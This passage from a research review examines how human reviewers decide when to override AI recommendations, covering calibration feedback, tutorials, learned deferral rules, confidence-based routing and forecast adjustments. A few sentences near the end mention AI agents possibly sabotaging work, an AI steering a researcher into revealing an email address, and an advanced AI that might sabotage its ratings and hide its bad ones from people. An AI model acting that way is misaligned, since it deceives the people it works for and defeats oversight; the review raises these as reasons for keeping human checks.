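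The second experiment compared three ways of correcting self-confidence, with 241 people and no AI. One group had to think of reasons why each answer might be wrong before stating their confidence. Another could bet coins on each answer. The third made 20 extra predictions with feedback before the main task. After each prediction, a screen showed the right answer, labelled the person's confidence as a match, overconfident or underconfident, and added the label to a coloured bar that recorded all of them so far. At the end, a summary showed the share of each label, the person's accuracy and average confidence, and their overall tendency, such as overconfidence. A chart showed their accuracy at five levels of confidence beside an ideal version.

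The labels after each case are less informative than the chart. Ma and colleagues define underconfidence as low confidence in a right answer and overconfidence as high confidence in a wrong one. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person is 60% sure of each of ten answers, and that 60% counts as low. She will get about six right and be told each time that she was underconfident. If she took those labels seriously, she would raise her confidence even though it was already accurate. The chart avoids this problem because it groups many answers together.

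The feedback session and thinking of counterarguments both improved calibration, but betting did not. People found the counterarguments more demanding, so Ma and colleagues chose feedback for the third experiment. All three methods also made people's answers more accurate, although two of them supplied no right answers. Ma and colleagues suspect the exercises simply made people think harder. Participants with no intervention had the worst-calibrated confidence, yet they rated it as more appropriate than the counterargument and feedback groups rated theirs.

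In the third experiment, 57 people had the feedback session and 60 did not, and then all of them worked with the AI. Those who had feedback were better calibrated and, when they disagreed with the AI, more often followed the more confident of the two. They overrode fewer of its correct recommendations, but the share of its wrong recommendations that they accepted (100% minus the catch rate) did not change significantly. Overall agreement with the AI didn't change significantly either, so there is no sign that feedback merely taught people to defer.

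The feedback group ended up more accurate than the AI's 75%, so more than half of its overrides must have been right. The other group did not beat the AI, so its hit rate was about half at best. By these measures, the feedback group resembles Reviewer B more than Reviewer A.

But the group that received feedback may simply have become better at predicting incomes. Its members had practised on 20 more cases and seen the correct answers, and their first answers, before any advice, were right 78% of the time, significantly more often than the other group's. When people's first answers differed from the AI's, the two groups' final decisions did not differ significantly in accuracy. Ma and colleagues consider this measure less dependent on task skill than the others. If feedback had mainly taught people when to trust their own answer over the AI's, the feedback group should have done better on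 it. A fairer comparison group would have practised on the same 20 cases and seen the answers, without the labels and charts.

Following the more confident party also causes some errors that better calibration can't prevent. Feedback reduced errors on the 13 of 20 cases where the AI was either confident and right or unsure and wrong. It increased errors on the seven misleading cases, six where the AI was unsure but right and one where it was confident but wrong. A well-calibrated AI that is 60% sure will be right six times in ten, and a more confident reviewer may overrule it each of those times. Over many cases, following the more confident party should still prevent more errors than it causes, but a reviewer who sees only a few results may not notice.

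Four of the AI's five errors came with low confidence, so they should have been relatively easy for a well-calibrated person to catch, but the catch rate did not clearly improve. With only five errors per participant, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Ma and colleagues suggest that the feedback hadn't improved calibration enough, that the misleading cases offset some of the benefit, and that people rely on AI for many reasons besides confidence.

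### A tutorial for people who misjudge themselves

Correcting underconfidence might do harm if it encourages people to override an AI that is better than they are. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reported something like this. In the study, 249 people answered six logic questions, each with four possible answers. They saw the AI's advice after giving a first answer to each question, and after all six they estimated how many of their final answers were right. They then answered four more questions, followed by another six and another estimate. For half the participants, the four middle questions were a tutorial that showed the right answer and, when they had chosen a wrong one, explained why the right answer was better. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

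In the first set, 101 people overestimated their score. They agreed with the AI less and were less accurate than the others. He et al. attribute this to the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate their performance. The table covers people who misjudged their first score and then had the tutorial. It includes relative self-reliance (rightly keeping their own answer) and relative AI reliance (rightly switching to the AI's).

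| | 37 who underestimated, before → after | 50 who overestimated, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| Agreement with the AI | 68% → 70% | 60% → 57% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |
| Relative AI reliance | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Accuracy compared with the AI alone (points) | +6 → −12 | −21 → −16 |

The last row subtracts the AI's accuracy of 67%, so it shows the net effect of all the overrides on accuracy. Overrides by people who had underestimated themselves went from helping to hurting, although these people made about as many as before. Overrides by the other group became less harmful. The first group's decline was statistically significant, but the second group's gains did not reach the strict threshold He and colleagues had set for testing several hypotheses.

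He et al. think the tutorial showed overconfident people their shortcomings. They think underconfident people learned that they were better than they had thought and saw the AI make mistakes, so they began to feel superior to it. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions, so it looked worse there than in the main sets. But people who felt superior to the AI should have agreed with it less, and the first group's agreement rose slightly. Average trust in the AI also barely changed across everyone whose self-assessment was off.

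Regression to the mean could explain much of this. Someone who scores unusually well by luck is more likely to have underestimated her score, and someone with bad luck is more likely to have overestimated it. On the next six questions, both should score closer to the average, which was 57% over the two sets. The standard deviation of people's scores over the 12 questions was 16 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about 14 if all the questions were equally hard, an assumption that somewhat overstates the role of luck. Even so, a group that had scored 73% would probably have lost most of its lead without any tutorial.

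The same problem affects the finding that the tutorial improved self-assessment. Participants who had misjudged themselves were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after. But the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate had been exactly right, so some improvement was likely even without the tutorial.

He and colleagues also compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't, which avoids the problem. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or reliance on the second set of questions. The researchers suggest that the tutorial's good and bad effects cancelled out, but it may have had little effect. Telling these apart would require comparing the people in the table with others who had misjudged themselves just as badly but received no tutorial. Without that comparison, harm to underconfident reviewers is plausible but unproven,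 and an employer who tries such a tutorial should check for it.

### Taking the blame for the AI's mistakes

Both experiments told people how good their own answers were. Feedback on only the final decision is easier to misread, as a chess experiment shows. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022), Chong, Zhang and colleagues studied how people's confidence in themselves and in an AI changed with experience. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023), by the same team, describes the set-up. A hundred people who knew the rules of chess each worked on 30 puzzles. For each one, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final move. They then learned whether the final move was good, and rated both their own ability and the AI's. For half of them, the AI gave good suggestions 80% of the time on the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time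 on the last ten. The other half had the bad AI first.

Chong and colleagues found that people's confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. When the AI was bad, people often blamed themselves for the results. Their self-confidence fell, so they accepted more bad suggestions and got more bad results.

The feedback made this mistake easy to make. Suppose a player abandons her own move for the AI's and learns that the final move was bad. She now knows that the AI's suggestion was bad, but not whether her own move was any better. The researchers had graded her first move too, but they didn't show her the grade. Seeing a good grade would have given her a reason to trust herself more.

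An override record that shows only final decisions and outcomes could mislead a reviewer in the same way. If she usually defers to a model that is getting worse, most of the failures in her record will be the model's, but they may look like hers. Showing her first judgments and their results would make the source clear. The chess data contain both moves and both grades, so other researchers could use them to calculate hit rates and catch rates.

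Self-confidence may matter less in other tasks. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* summarises the chess study and another in which people designed trusses, the frameworks of bars that support roofs and bridges. The truss designers accepted more of the AI's suggestions when they had more confidence in it and fewer when they had more confidence in themselves. Their self-confidence fell when the AI's accuracy changed, even when it improved. The researchers concluded that designers misinterpreted the feedback, which left them with the wrong amount of confidence in both themselves and the AI.

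People also have trouble judging themselves when they decide which cases to hand over to an AI. In Fügener, Grahl and colleagues' *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, people classified items with an AI that was better at the task than they were. The combination did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to pass to people, but not when people chose which cases to pass to the AI.

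According to Fügener and colleagues' 2019 working paper, participants delegated poorly because they couldn't tell which cases they were good at. They seemed to appreciate the AI's help and tried hard to follow a delegation strategy that the researchers gave them, whereas some of the students who bet on themselves at Fort Sill apparently disliked giving work to a machine. In Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce's terms, Fügener and colleagues' participants made an appraisal error, not an action error, so feedback should in principle be able to help. A reviewer deciding whether to override has a slightly easier task because she can see where the AI disagrees with her, while these participants had to rely on their own poor sense of which cases were difficult.

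### When self-confidence follows the AI's

Even well-calibrated self-confidence may not last once people work with an AI. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people each make 120 income predictions. They worked alone for 40 cases, with an AI for 40, and alone again for the last 40. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Without help, people were right 64% of the time. After each case, half the participants learned whether they had been right and, when working with the AI, whether it had been right too.

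During the middle stage, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. The shift was moderate and persisted, somewhat weaker, after the AI was gone. It happened whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided by itself while they watched. Accuracy did not change, so the shift made calibration worse for most people. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level made them more overconfident. Another 25 were even more confident than the AI, so moving towards its level improved their calibration.

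The shift also made self-confidence less useful for telling which people were more accurate. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 in the middle stage and 0.03 in the last, and neither value was clearly different from zero.

A reviewer whose confidence has drifted in this way will override too much. Suppose she is right 64% of the time but feels 80% sure, and she disagrees with a well-calibrated AI that is 75% sure. She will overrule it, although she has only a 37% chance of being right. Consistent with this, among the 90 people the AI advised, those with worse calibration overrode more of its correct recommendations and had lower final accuracy. They also accepted fewer of its wrong recommendations, so they may have caught more errors.

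Feedback after each case weakened the drift. The confidence of people who received it moved less towards the AI's while they worked with it, and in the last stage the gap between their confidence and the AI's was not significantly different from the gap at the start. Li and colleagues attribute this to feedback keeping people's confidence tied to their results. They don't report whether feedback improved the choice of overrides, so its effect on hit rates and catch rates is unknown.

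Every group in the experiment worked with the AI, so some of the drift towards the AI's confidence may have had another cause. Most people began less confident than the AI, so anything that raised their confidence, including practice, would have looked like drift. Li and colleagues respond that some people who began more confident than the AI became less so. But people who start at an extreme tend to move towards the middle anyway. A group that worked alone throughout would have shown how much of the change was due to the AI.

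Li and colleagues also suggest that a less confident AI could help to calibrate overconfident people. But if designers do this by making the AI understate its confidence, for example by displaying 65% when it is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who compares her confidence with the AI's will overrule it too often, even if her own is perfectly calibrated. Ma and colleagues recommend checking that the AI's confidence is well calibrated before trying to correct people's.

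Other studies suggest that working with AI can make people overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), AI help improved scores on questions from a law school admission test, but people overestimated how well they had done. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely were 7.7 points more confident in their final decisions than students who worked alone. When the task included reflection, the difference was 3.9 points. Students with a more accurate idea of how much they had relied on the AI accepted less of its wrong advice (a correlation of −0.44). The researchers measured everything in the same session, so they don't claim that self-awareness caused the better choices.

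People's answers can also move towards the AI's over time. *The Confidence Equation* (*Journal of Management Studies*) describes six studies of corporate credit ratings. Over three sessions, people's first estimates grew more similar to the AI's suggestions and their overall accuracy rose. They may have been learning from a good adviser. But a reviewer whose judgment has grown similar to the model's is less likely to notice its errors, so her catch rate could fall even as her own judgments improve.

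*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* offers more encouraging recent evidence on whether confidence can help people choose their overrides. Participants made a first decision, saw the AI's advice, then made a second decision and rated their confidence in it. They were more confident when they rightly rejected wrong advice than when they wrongly rejected good advice. Their confidence therefore carried some information about which overrides to keep, as it did for Reviewer I but not for Reviewer H. An override record could include a confidence rating for each override and later show how often the reviewer was right at each confidence level. Confidence was a worse guide to when to accept advice, since people who rightly switched to the AI's answer were no more confident than people who were making a mistake.

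## Experiments on which kinds of case reviewers should keep

The type of case, like a reviewer's confidence, can help her decide which recommendations to override. An employer that knows on which types its reviewers beat the model can teach them to rely on their own judgment there, or send them those cases. It can't identify these types from an overall score, which would not have shown that Liang and colleagues' students beat their aid on easy images and trailed it on hard ones.

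### Choosing which examples to teach

If an employer shows reviewers a random selection of old cases, many might teach them nothing new. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way to choose a few examples that should improve people's decisions as much as possible.

Their method assumes that a person starts with a habit, such as accepting the model's answer whenever she feels unsure. After a lesson on one case, she applies it to new cases that seem similar enough and otherwise keeps to her habit. A program then chooses the lessons:

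1. For each case in a set with known answers, compare the person's expected error with the model's. Whichever has the lower error should decide that case.
2. Take a candidate case and draw a boundary around it that encloses the cases most similar to it. In the strictest version, the same party should decide every case inside.
3. Calculate how many errors the person would avoid if she applied the candidate's lesson to everything inside the boundary.
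4. Keep the case and boundary that avoid the most errors. Then search again, counting only errors that the lessons chosen so far don't prevent.

The radiologist in the earlier example was right on 18 of the 20 scans for which she knew the patient's history, while the model was right on 12. If she habitually accepted the model's answer, a lesson about those scans would give her six more right answers, so the program would choose it before a lesson that gave her two. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, with the strictest boundaries, this procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement possible with the best set of lessons of the same size. The proof applies only to people who learn exactly as the method assumes.

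In simulations, the method depended heavily on information about which cases the learner got wrong. With that information, simulated learners were 6.4 percentage points short of the best achievable accuracy after 30 lessons, compared with 16.7 points for learners who had no lessons. Without it, the shortfall was 13.5 points, so the lessons did little good. An employer who wants to choose lessons this way therefore needs reviewers' first judgments, which a log of final decisions doesn't contain.

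The method's main test used 150 crowdworkers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so a correct lesson would name a topic on which the AI was good or bad. Fifty of the crowdworkers worked through nine chosen examples. After answering each one, they saw the right answer and the AI's answer, then two contrasting passages from either side of the boundary and a list of typical words. Finally, they wrote a rule in their own words.

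They then got 15 new questions without feedback. For each, they could answer themselves or let the AI answer, but they couldn't see its answer first. Another 50 people had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before choosing. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer's, from 0 to 100. The last two columns split the taught group by whether people had written correct rules.

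| | Not taught | Taught | Taught, correct rules | Taught, incorrect rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 57.6 | 58.2 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Questions they answered themselves | 57.6 | 67.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 57.8 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Share left to the AI | 49% | 55% | 53% | 59% |

Teaching made no difference to the overall score. People who were taught did better on the questions they kept and worse on those they handed over. The comparison may understate the benefit, because the untaught group could check whether the AI's answer matched their own before they pressed the button.

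Only 25 of the 50 taught people wrote correct rules. Their higher scores don't prove that the rules helped, since careful readers would probably both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. People also didn't consistently follow the rules they had written, so knowing which cases to keep is evidently not enough to make them choose well. The AI was always right on its good topics, so anyone who handed over only those questions would have scored close to 100 on them, but people with correct rules scored 53.4.

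### Describing the cases in plain language

If half of the participants can't work out the lesson from examples, a program could state it for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the whole process:

1. Have some people do the task alone and then with the AI. Record where they are right and when they choose to use the AI's answer.
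2. Convert each case and the AI's output into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, as if on a map.
3. Search the map for regions where people's present habits cost the most accuracy. A region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same party should be the better choice for most of its cases.
4. Give a language model examples from inside and outside the region, and ask it to describe what distinguishes them. Find the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, then ask for a better description. Repeat this a few times.
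5. Teach people one region at a time. They answer an example and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see the region's description, its other cases, both parties' accuracy there, and advice to use or ignore the AI.

At the end, each person repeats the lessons they got wrong. The repeated descriptions in step 4 matter because a first attempt can leave out something important. For one region of road photographs, the language model's first description mentioned highways at night but not that they were empty. After the program found a busy city street that nearly fitted, the revised description included the lack of traffic.

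The researchers tested the training on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In one, people looked for traffic lights in 20 blurred photographs taken from cars. In the other, they answered 15 multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
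| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, after training on regions | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, after simpler training | 80.4% | not tested |
| With advice beside each case but no training | 81.4% | 69.8% |

For traffic lights, training significantly raised accuracy, by 5.4 points. Trained people also used the AI's answer more often, for 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%. But accepting every AI answer would have given them an accuracy of only 79.0%, so relying on the AI more often can't by itself explain the 82.6% they achieved. They had become better either at choosing when to use the AI or at spotting traffic lights.

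The simpler training used practice and feedback on regions from an older method, without descriptions. It led people to press the button almost as often (24.4%), and its effect on accuracy was not significant. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the new training did more than make people familiar with the task, and that people may have learned something useful from the regions the new program found. However, the two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that one training worked better than the other.

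Training had no effect on the exam questions. The researchers suggest that people already knew when to be careful, because GPT-3.5 often wrote in its explanations that the answer was unclear. The AI was also 20 points more accurate than people working alone, which left fewer questions for people to keep. Advice beside each question seemed to lower performance, though the drop could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

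### Short tutorials on weak spots

An easier option is to tell reviewers where the model tends to fail. Everyone in the 2023 experiments, including people without training, first read a card that did this. For the traffic lights, the card gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of image. Every group saw the card, so the experiment doesn't measure its effect, but people with the card and the AI still did no better than people working alone.

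The categories may have been part of the problem. According to the card, the AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four, and 86% of those with none. But a reviewer who is trying to find out whether an image contains a traffic light can't sort images by how many there are. Categories such as night-time highways are more useful because she can recognise them before she knows the answer.

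Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a more encouraging result from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who taught crowdworkers about an AI that answered questions about pictures. After seeing seven hand-picked examples, people became better at detecting when the AI had failed. The paper also cites Ming Yin and colleagues, who found that telling people an AI's accuracy affected their trust, but that the effect soon faded once they saw the AI at work. A four-question tutorial by He and colleagues, which taught people about their own errors, made no overall difference to accuracy.

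There is some evidence that a few good examples can help people notice errors, but little that a short tutorial improves their final decisions. The categories taught in training of any length must be based on enough cases to be reliable, and the employer must check them again whenever the model changes.

### Sending people the cases on which the AI is unsure

Instead of teaching reviewers, an employer can let a program decide which cases they see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's AI model, was factually accurate.

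The researchers built an AI rater that searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as final. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. If confidence was above 62%, they used the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority vote of several people recruited online.

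Over the whole set, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and people's majority votes on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences below the threshold, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences therefore raised overall accuracy by

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) / 1,918 = 1.6 percentage points

to 89.3%. The method worked because the AI's accuracy fell sharply as its confidence fell, while people's accuracy fell much less. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so it might be smaller on new ones.

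Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with these sentences, even though it was worse at them. They compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and varied which parts of the AI's work each group saw. One group had no help, another saw only search results and quoted evidence, and others also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence.

When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw only the evidence judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right (86%), but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

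A likely explanation is that the AI's evidence is often sound even when its conclusion isn't. Someone who reads the quotations without the verdict has to draw her own conclusion and may avoid the AI's mistake. Once she sees the verdict, she can accept it without doing that work. Showing search results without selected quotations, or arguments for both possible verdicts, neither helped nor hurt people, apparently because these displays were too weak.

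These figures also show how the evidence affected the choice of overrides. People in the evidence group couldn't see the AI's verdict, but an employer who used their answers would override the AI wherever they disagreed with it. The AI was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong on the other 111, so an average person who rated all of them would get approximately these results.

| | No help | Evidence only |
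|---|---|---|
| Right overrides | 68 | 71 |
| Wrong overrides | 49 | 35 |
| Hit rate | 58% | 67% |
| Catch rate | 62% | 64% |

The evidence removed about 14 wrong overrides and no right ones, much like the improvement in Reviewer B.

In a later round, people from the same pool had become much better at the task, with the accuracy of individual ratings on the full set rising from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. The study's best result, an overall accuracy of 91.3%, used majority votes from people who had seen the evidence. Some of them had taken part before, so part of the gain over 89.3% may have come from experience.

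### Where people help less

Fact-checking may suit this approach unusually well. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using exam questions, logic puzzles, long texts, factual searches and transcripts in which a person or an AI might be deceptive. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

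On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. The best routing rule based on confidence reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. It had answered 46 of them correctly and 76 incorrectly. In one condition, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the AI split the question into smaller ones, and people answered the ones it was unsure about.

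| People's accuracy | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain of 5.3 points was not significant, yet people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. So the suggestions mostly helped people with questions the AI could already answer. With them, people were right on 38.3% of the 122 questions, hardly more than the AI's 37.7%.

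The AI's confidence was a poor way to find the questions that people should keep, especially in the tests of deception, where the AI was no more confident when right than when wrong. In one set of transcripts, which showed AI agents that might be sabotaging their work, the AI misjudged about 40% of cases while remaining highly confident.

The type of question was more informative. Xu and colleagues read through the disagreements and found that people tended to notice manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, such as an AI steering a researcher into revealing an email address. The AI was better at spotting suspicious links and wrong amounts in routine transactions. In the factual searches, all 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one lookup.

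These patterns could guide routing or teaching, but the researchers found them by reading the same questions they wanted to explain, so someone should first test them on new questions. The participants were not experts, and experts might do better on the science questions. But the best models are now considerably stronger than GPT-5-mini, so they probably leave people fewer errors to catch.

### Reviewers who trail the AI on every requirement

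A court study shows how scores by case type can also mislead. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment, but it must first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that does these checks for the Los Angeles court. For each requirement, it recommends an answer and quotes the supporting passages from the case files.

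The study randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The table shows the percentage of right answers on each requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Evidence for the balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
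| Evidence for the debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Complete record of who owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students working alone did worse than the AI on all seven requirements. Feedback by requirement would therefore have favored accepting every recommendation. But students with the assistant did better than the AI on six of the seven, although this may have been due to chance. They were also about a quarter faster than students without it.

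The assisted students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they also made many wrong overrides. Each group completed 204 reviews, or 1,428 decisions on the seven requirements, and the AI was wrong on about 104 of these decisions. The students caught more than half of these errors, so they made at least 53 correct overrides. Their average accuracy was only about one point above the AI's, a net gain of about 14 decisions, so at least 39 of their overrides must have been wrong. Probably no more than about 60% of their overrides were correct.

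If all errors mattered equally, those overrides would have been barely worth making, but a missed defect can cost someone part of their wages. Sorting the cases by requirement was also the wrong approach. The students could still see in each case whether a quoted passage supported the AI's recommendation. A lesson such as "override when the quotation doesn't show the date" would probably help them more than a score for each requirement.

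### Accepting an AI judge's findings

High agreement with an AI doesn't show whether reviewers are choosing well. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company reviews AI-made video advertisements. AI judges look for problems, such as a suitcase with a misplaced wheel. Human reviewers accept or reject each finding and add any problems the judges missed.

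Five of the company's reviewers reviewed 120 ads containing 562 scenes and accepted 75% of the AI judge's findings about the product. But when people labelled a separate set of 120 scenes without seeing the judge's output, they found defects in only 46% of the scenes it had flagged.

Both figures can be right. The product judge flagged 47% of the separately labelled scenes, which implies it caught about 26 of 29 defective scenes and wrongly flagged about 30 of 91 sound ones. In the review round, it flagged 70% of scenes. If it made errors at the same rates, about 65% of those scenes were defective and about 84% of its flags were right. Accepting 75% of them would then not indicate too much trust. But the judge may instead have raised more false alarms in that round, and nobody labelled those scenes independently.

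Hiding the judge's findings greatly reduced how often reviewers marked the product wrong. On 60 of the ads, the majority of reviewers marked it wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the findings. Two reviewers who saw the same ads without findings marked it wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of them had reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with findings and 19% without.

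Either the AI's findings helped people notice many defects they had overlooked, or people saw defects because the AI had suggested them. Some evidence supports the first explanation. One reviewer saw the ads both with and without findings. Without them, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads but only 12% in the last 20, and spent less and less time on each ad. This decline did not occur with findings.

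The reviewers didn't accept everything, either. They rejected 153 of the 187 problems that another AI judge had flagged in the narrator's pronunciation. Of the findings about the product, they accepted 90% of those about garbled text but 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings. They evidently treated some kinds of finding differently from others, but Agarwaal and colleagues can't say whether they accepted the right ones. To build an override record from such reviews, a company would need correct answers from people who hadn't seen the findings, because if it used the reviewers' own marks, any false alarm they had accepted would count as a success for the AI.

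### Routing or teaching

If an employer already knows which cases people judge better than the model, teaching people to recognise those cases may seem roundabout. A program can apply a rule for assigning cases every time, whereas people forget, misunderstand or ignore it. Half of the people in Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 experiment drew the wrong lessons, and the other half drew the right ones but often didn't follow them. Fügener and colleagues likewise found that an AI was better than people at choosing which cases people should handle.

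In theory, teaching reviewers which cases to keep could work almost as well as routing cases by program. One of the 2021 simulations paired a model that was right about 90% of the time with an expert who recognised six of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed at the others. A program that chose who should decide each image reached 97.1% accuracy, and a simulated person who learned perfectly from 14 examples reached 96.5%. The advantage of routing therefore depends mostly on how far real people fall short of that perfect learning.

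But a routing program can send people only the errors it predicts. At DeepMind, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125, more than half, were among sentences on which the AI was confident, so nobody would have checked them. On Xu and colleagues' deception tests, confidence would not have helped to find the errors. Mozannar and colleagues point out that conditions may also change after the routing program has learned its rule, and that a person who makes the final decision can adapt and notice unexpected mistakes.

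A program also can't use information that only the reviewer has. If a caller has just explained that the father is in prison, the program may still leave that family to the model. Employers could partly solve this by letting reviewers claim a case when they know something that isn't in the data. But reviewers would then have to recognise when such information matters, which is what the training is meant to teach them.

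Another reason to teach reviewers is that someone must still be able to disagree with the AI. The law may require a person to make the final decision. Jain and colleagues also argue that people should stay involved even if AI raters become better overall, because human values change and an advanced AI might sabotage its ratings. Such an AI could also hide its bad ratings from people if its own confidence determined which ratings they saw.

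These are good reasons not to rely on routing alone, but they don't show that current training methods work. The clearest gain came from one task with blurred photographs, and the other experiments found no overall benefit. Routing is safer when a program can recognise a type of case and it is well established that people do better on it than the model. Training is more useful for cases involving private information or unusual errors, which a program can't recognise in advance.

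An employer that uses routing should also send people a random sample of the cases it would leave to the AI. Reviewers who see only the cases where the AI is unsure will think it is less accurate than it is, and nobody will find out if it starts to fail on the cases where it is confident. A 5% sample of the confident verdicts at DeepMind would contain about 82 sentences, and the AI would have got about six of them wrong. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a large rise in errors, but not a small one.

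## Demand planners and weather forecasters scored against their models

Most of the experiments so far lasted a few hours or days and used tasks that researchers had chosen for convenience. Demand planners, who forecast how much of each product a company will sell, and weather forecasters have worked with statistical models for decades. Both jobs are well suited to learning from overrides because the computer stores the model's forecast and the outcome is known within days or months, whether or not anyone changed that forecast. A screener in Allegheny County who closes a case may never learn the outcome.

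### Forecast value added

The most common routine in supply-chain companies is for a program to make the first forecast and for planners to adjust it, according to Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. To find out whether an adjustment helped, companies calculate its *forecast value added*, or FVA:

FVA = |sales − model's forecast| − |sales − adjusted forecast|

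The first term is the size of the model's error, and the second is the size of the planner's. FVA is positive when the planner's forecast was closer to actual demand.

Suppose a model forecasts sales of 1,000 packs of a medicine, a planner raises the forecast to 1,300, and the company sells 1,100. The model missed by 100 and the planner by 200, so FVA is −100. She was right that the model's forecast was too low, but she raised it too far. If she had raised it to 1,150, she would have missed by 50, and FVA would have been +50. An adjustment helps if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the change needed, so any increase below 200 would have helped here.

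A planner can therefore raise her hit rate without learning which products to adjust. If she halves all her adjustments, every one that would have helped still helps, and some that would have gone too far now help as well. Someone reviewing yes/no recommendations can't partly defer to the model in this way. The catch rate also has no obvious counterpart for planners, because nearly every sales forecast is at least slightly wrong. A planner's record should include the direction and size of each adjustment as well as whether it helped.

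Many planners may not use such a record. Legerstee and Franses cite two 2009 surveys in which 75% and 35.5% of forecasters said they used feedback on accuracy.

### What planners' adjustments are worth

The widest evidence comes from *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which combined data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though this varied between datasets. Planners who raised a forecast were more likely to make it worse. Lowering a forecast typically improved it, particularly when the reduction was large.

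Optimism could explain the difference. A planner who hopes for good sales needs little evidence to raise a forecast but probably wants a strong reason, such as the loss of a big customer, before cutting one heavily. If so, large cuts do well because of the reasons behind them, and an employer who told planners to make larger cuts would be disappointed. Legerstee and Franses complain that published advice to planners is vague and sometimes contradictory, since some researchers recommend smaller adjustments and others larger ones.

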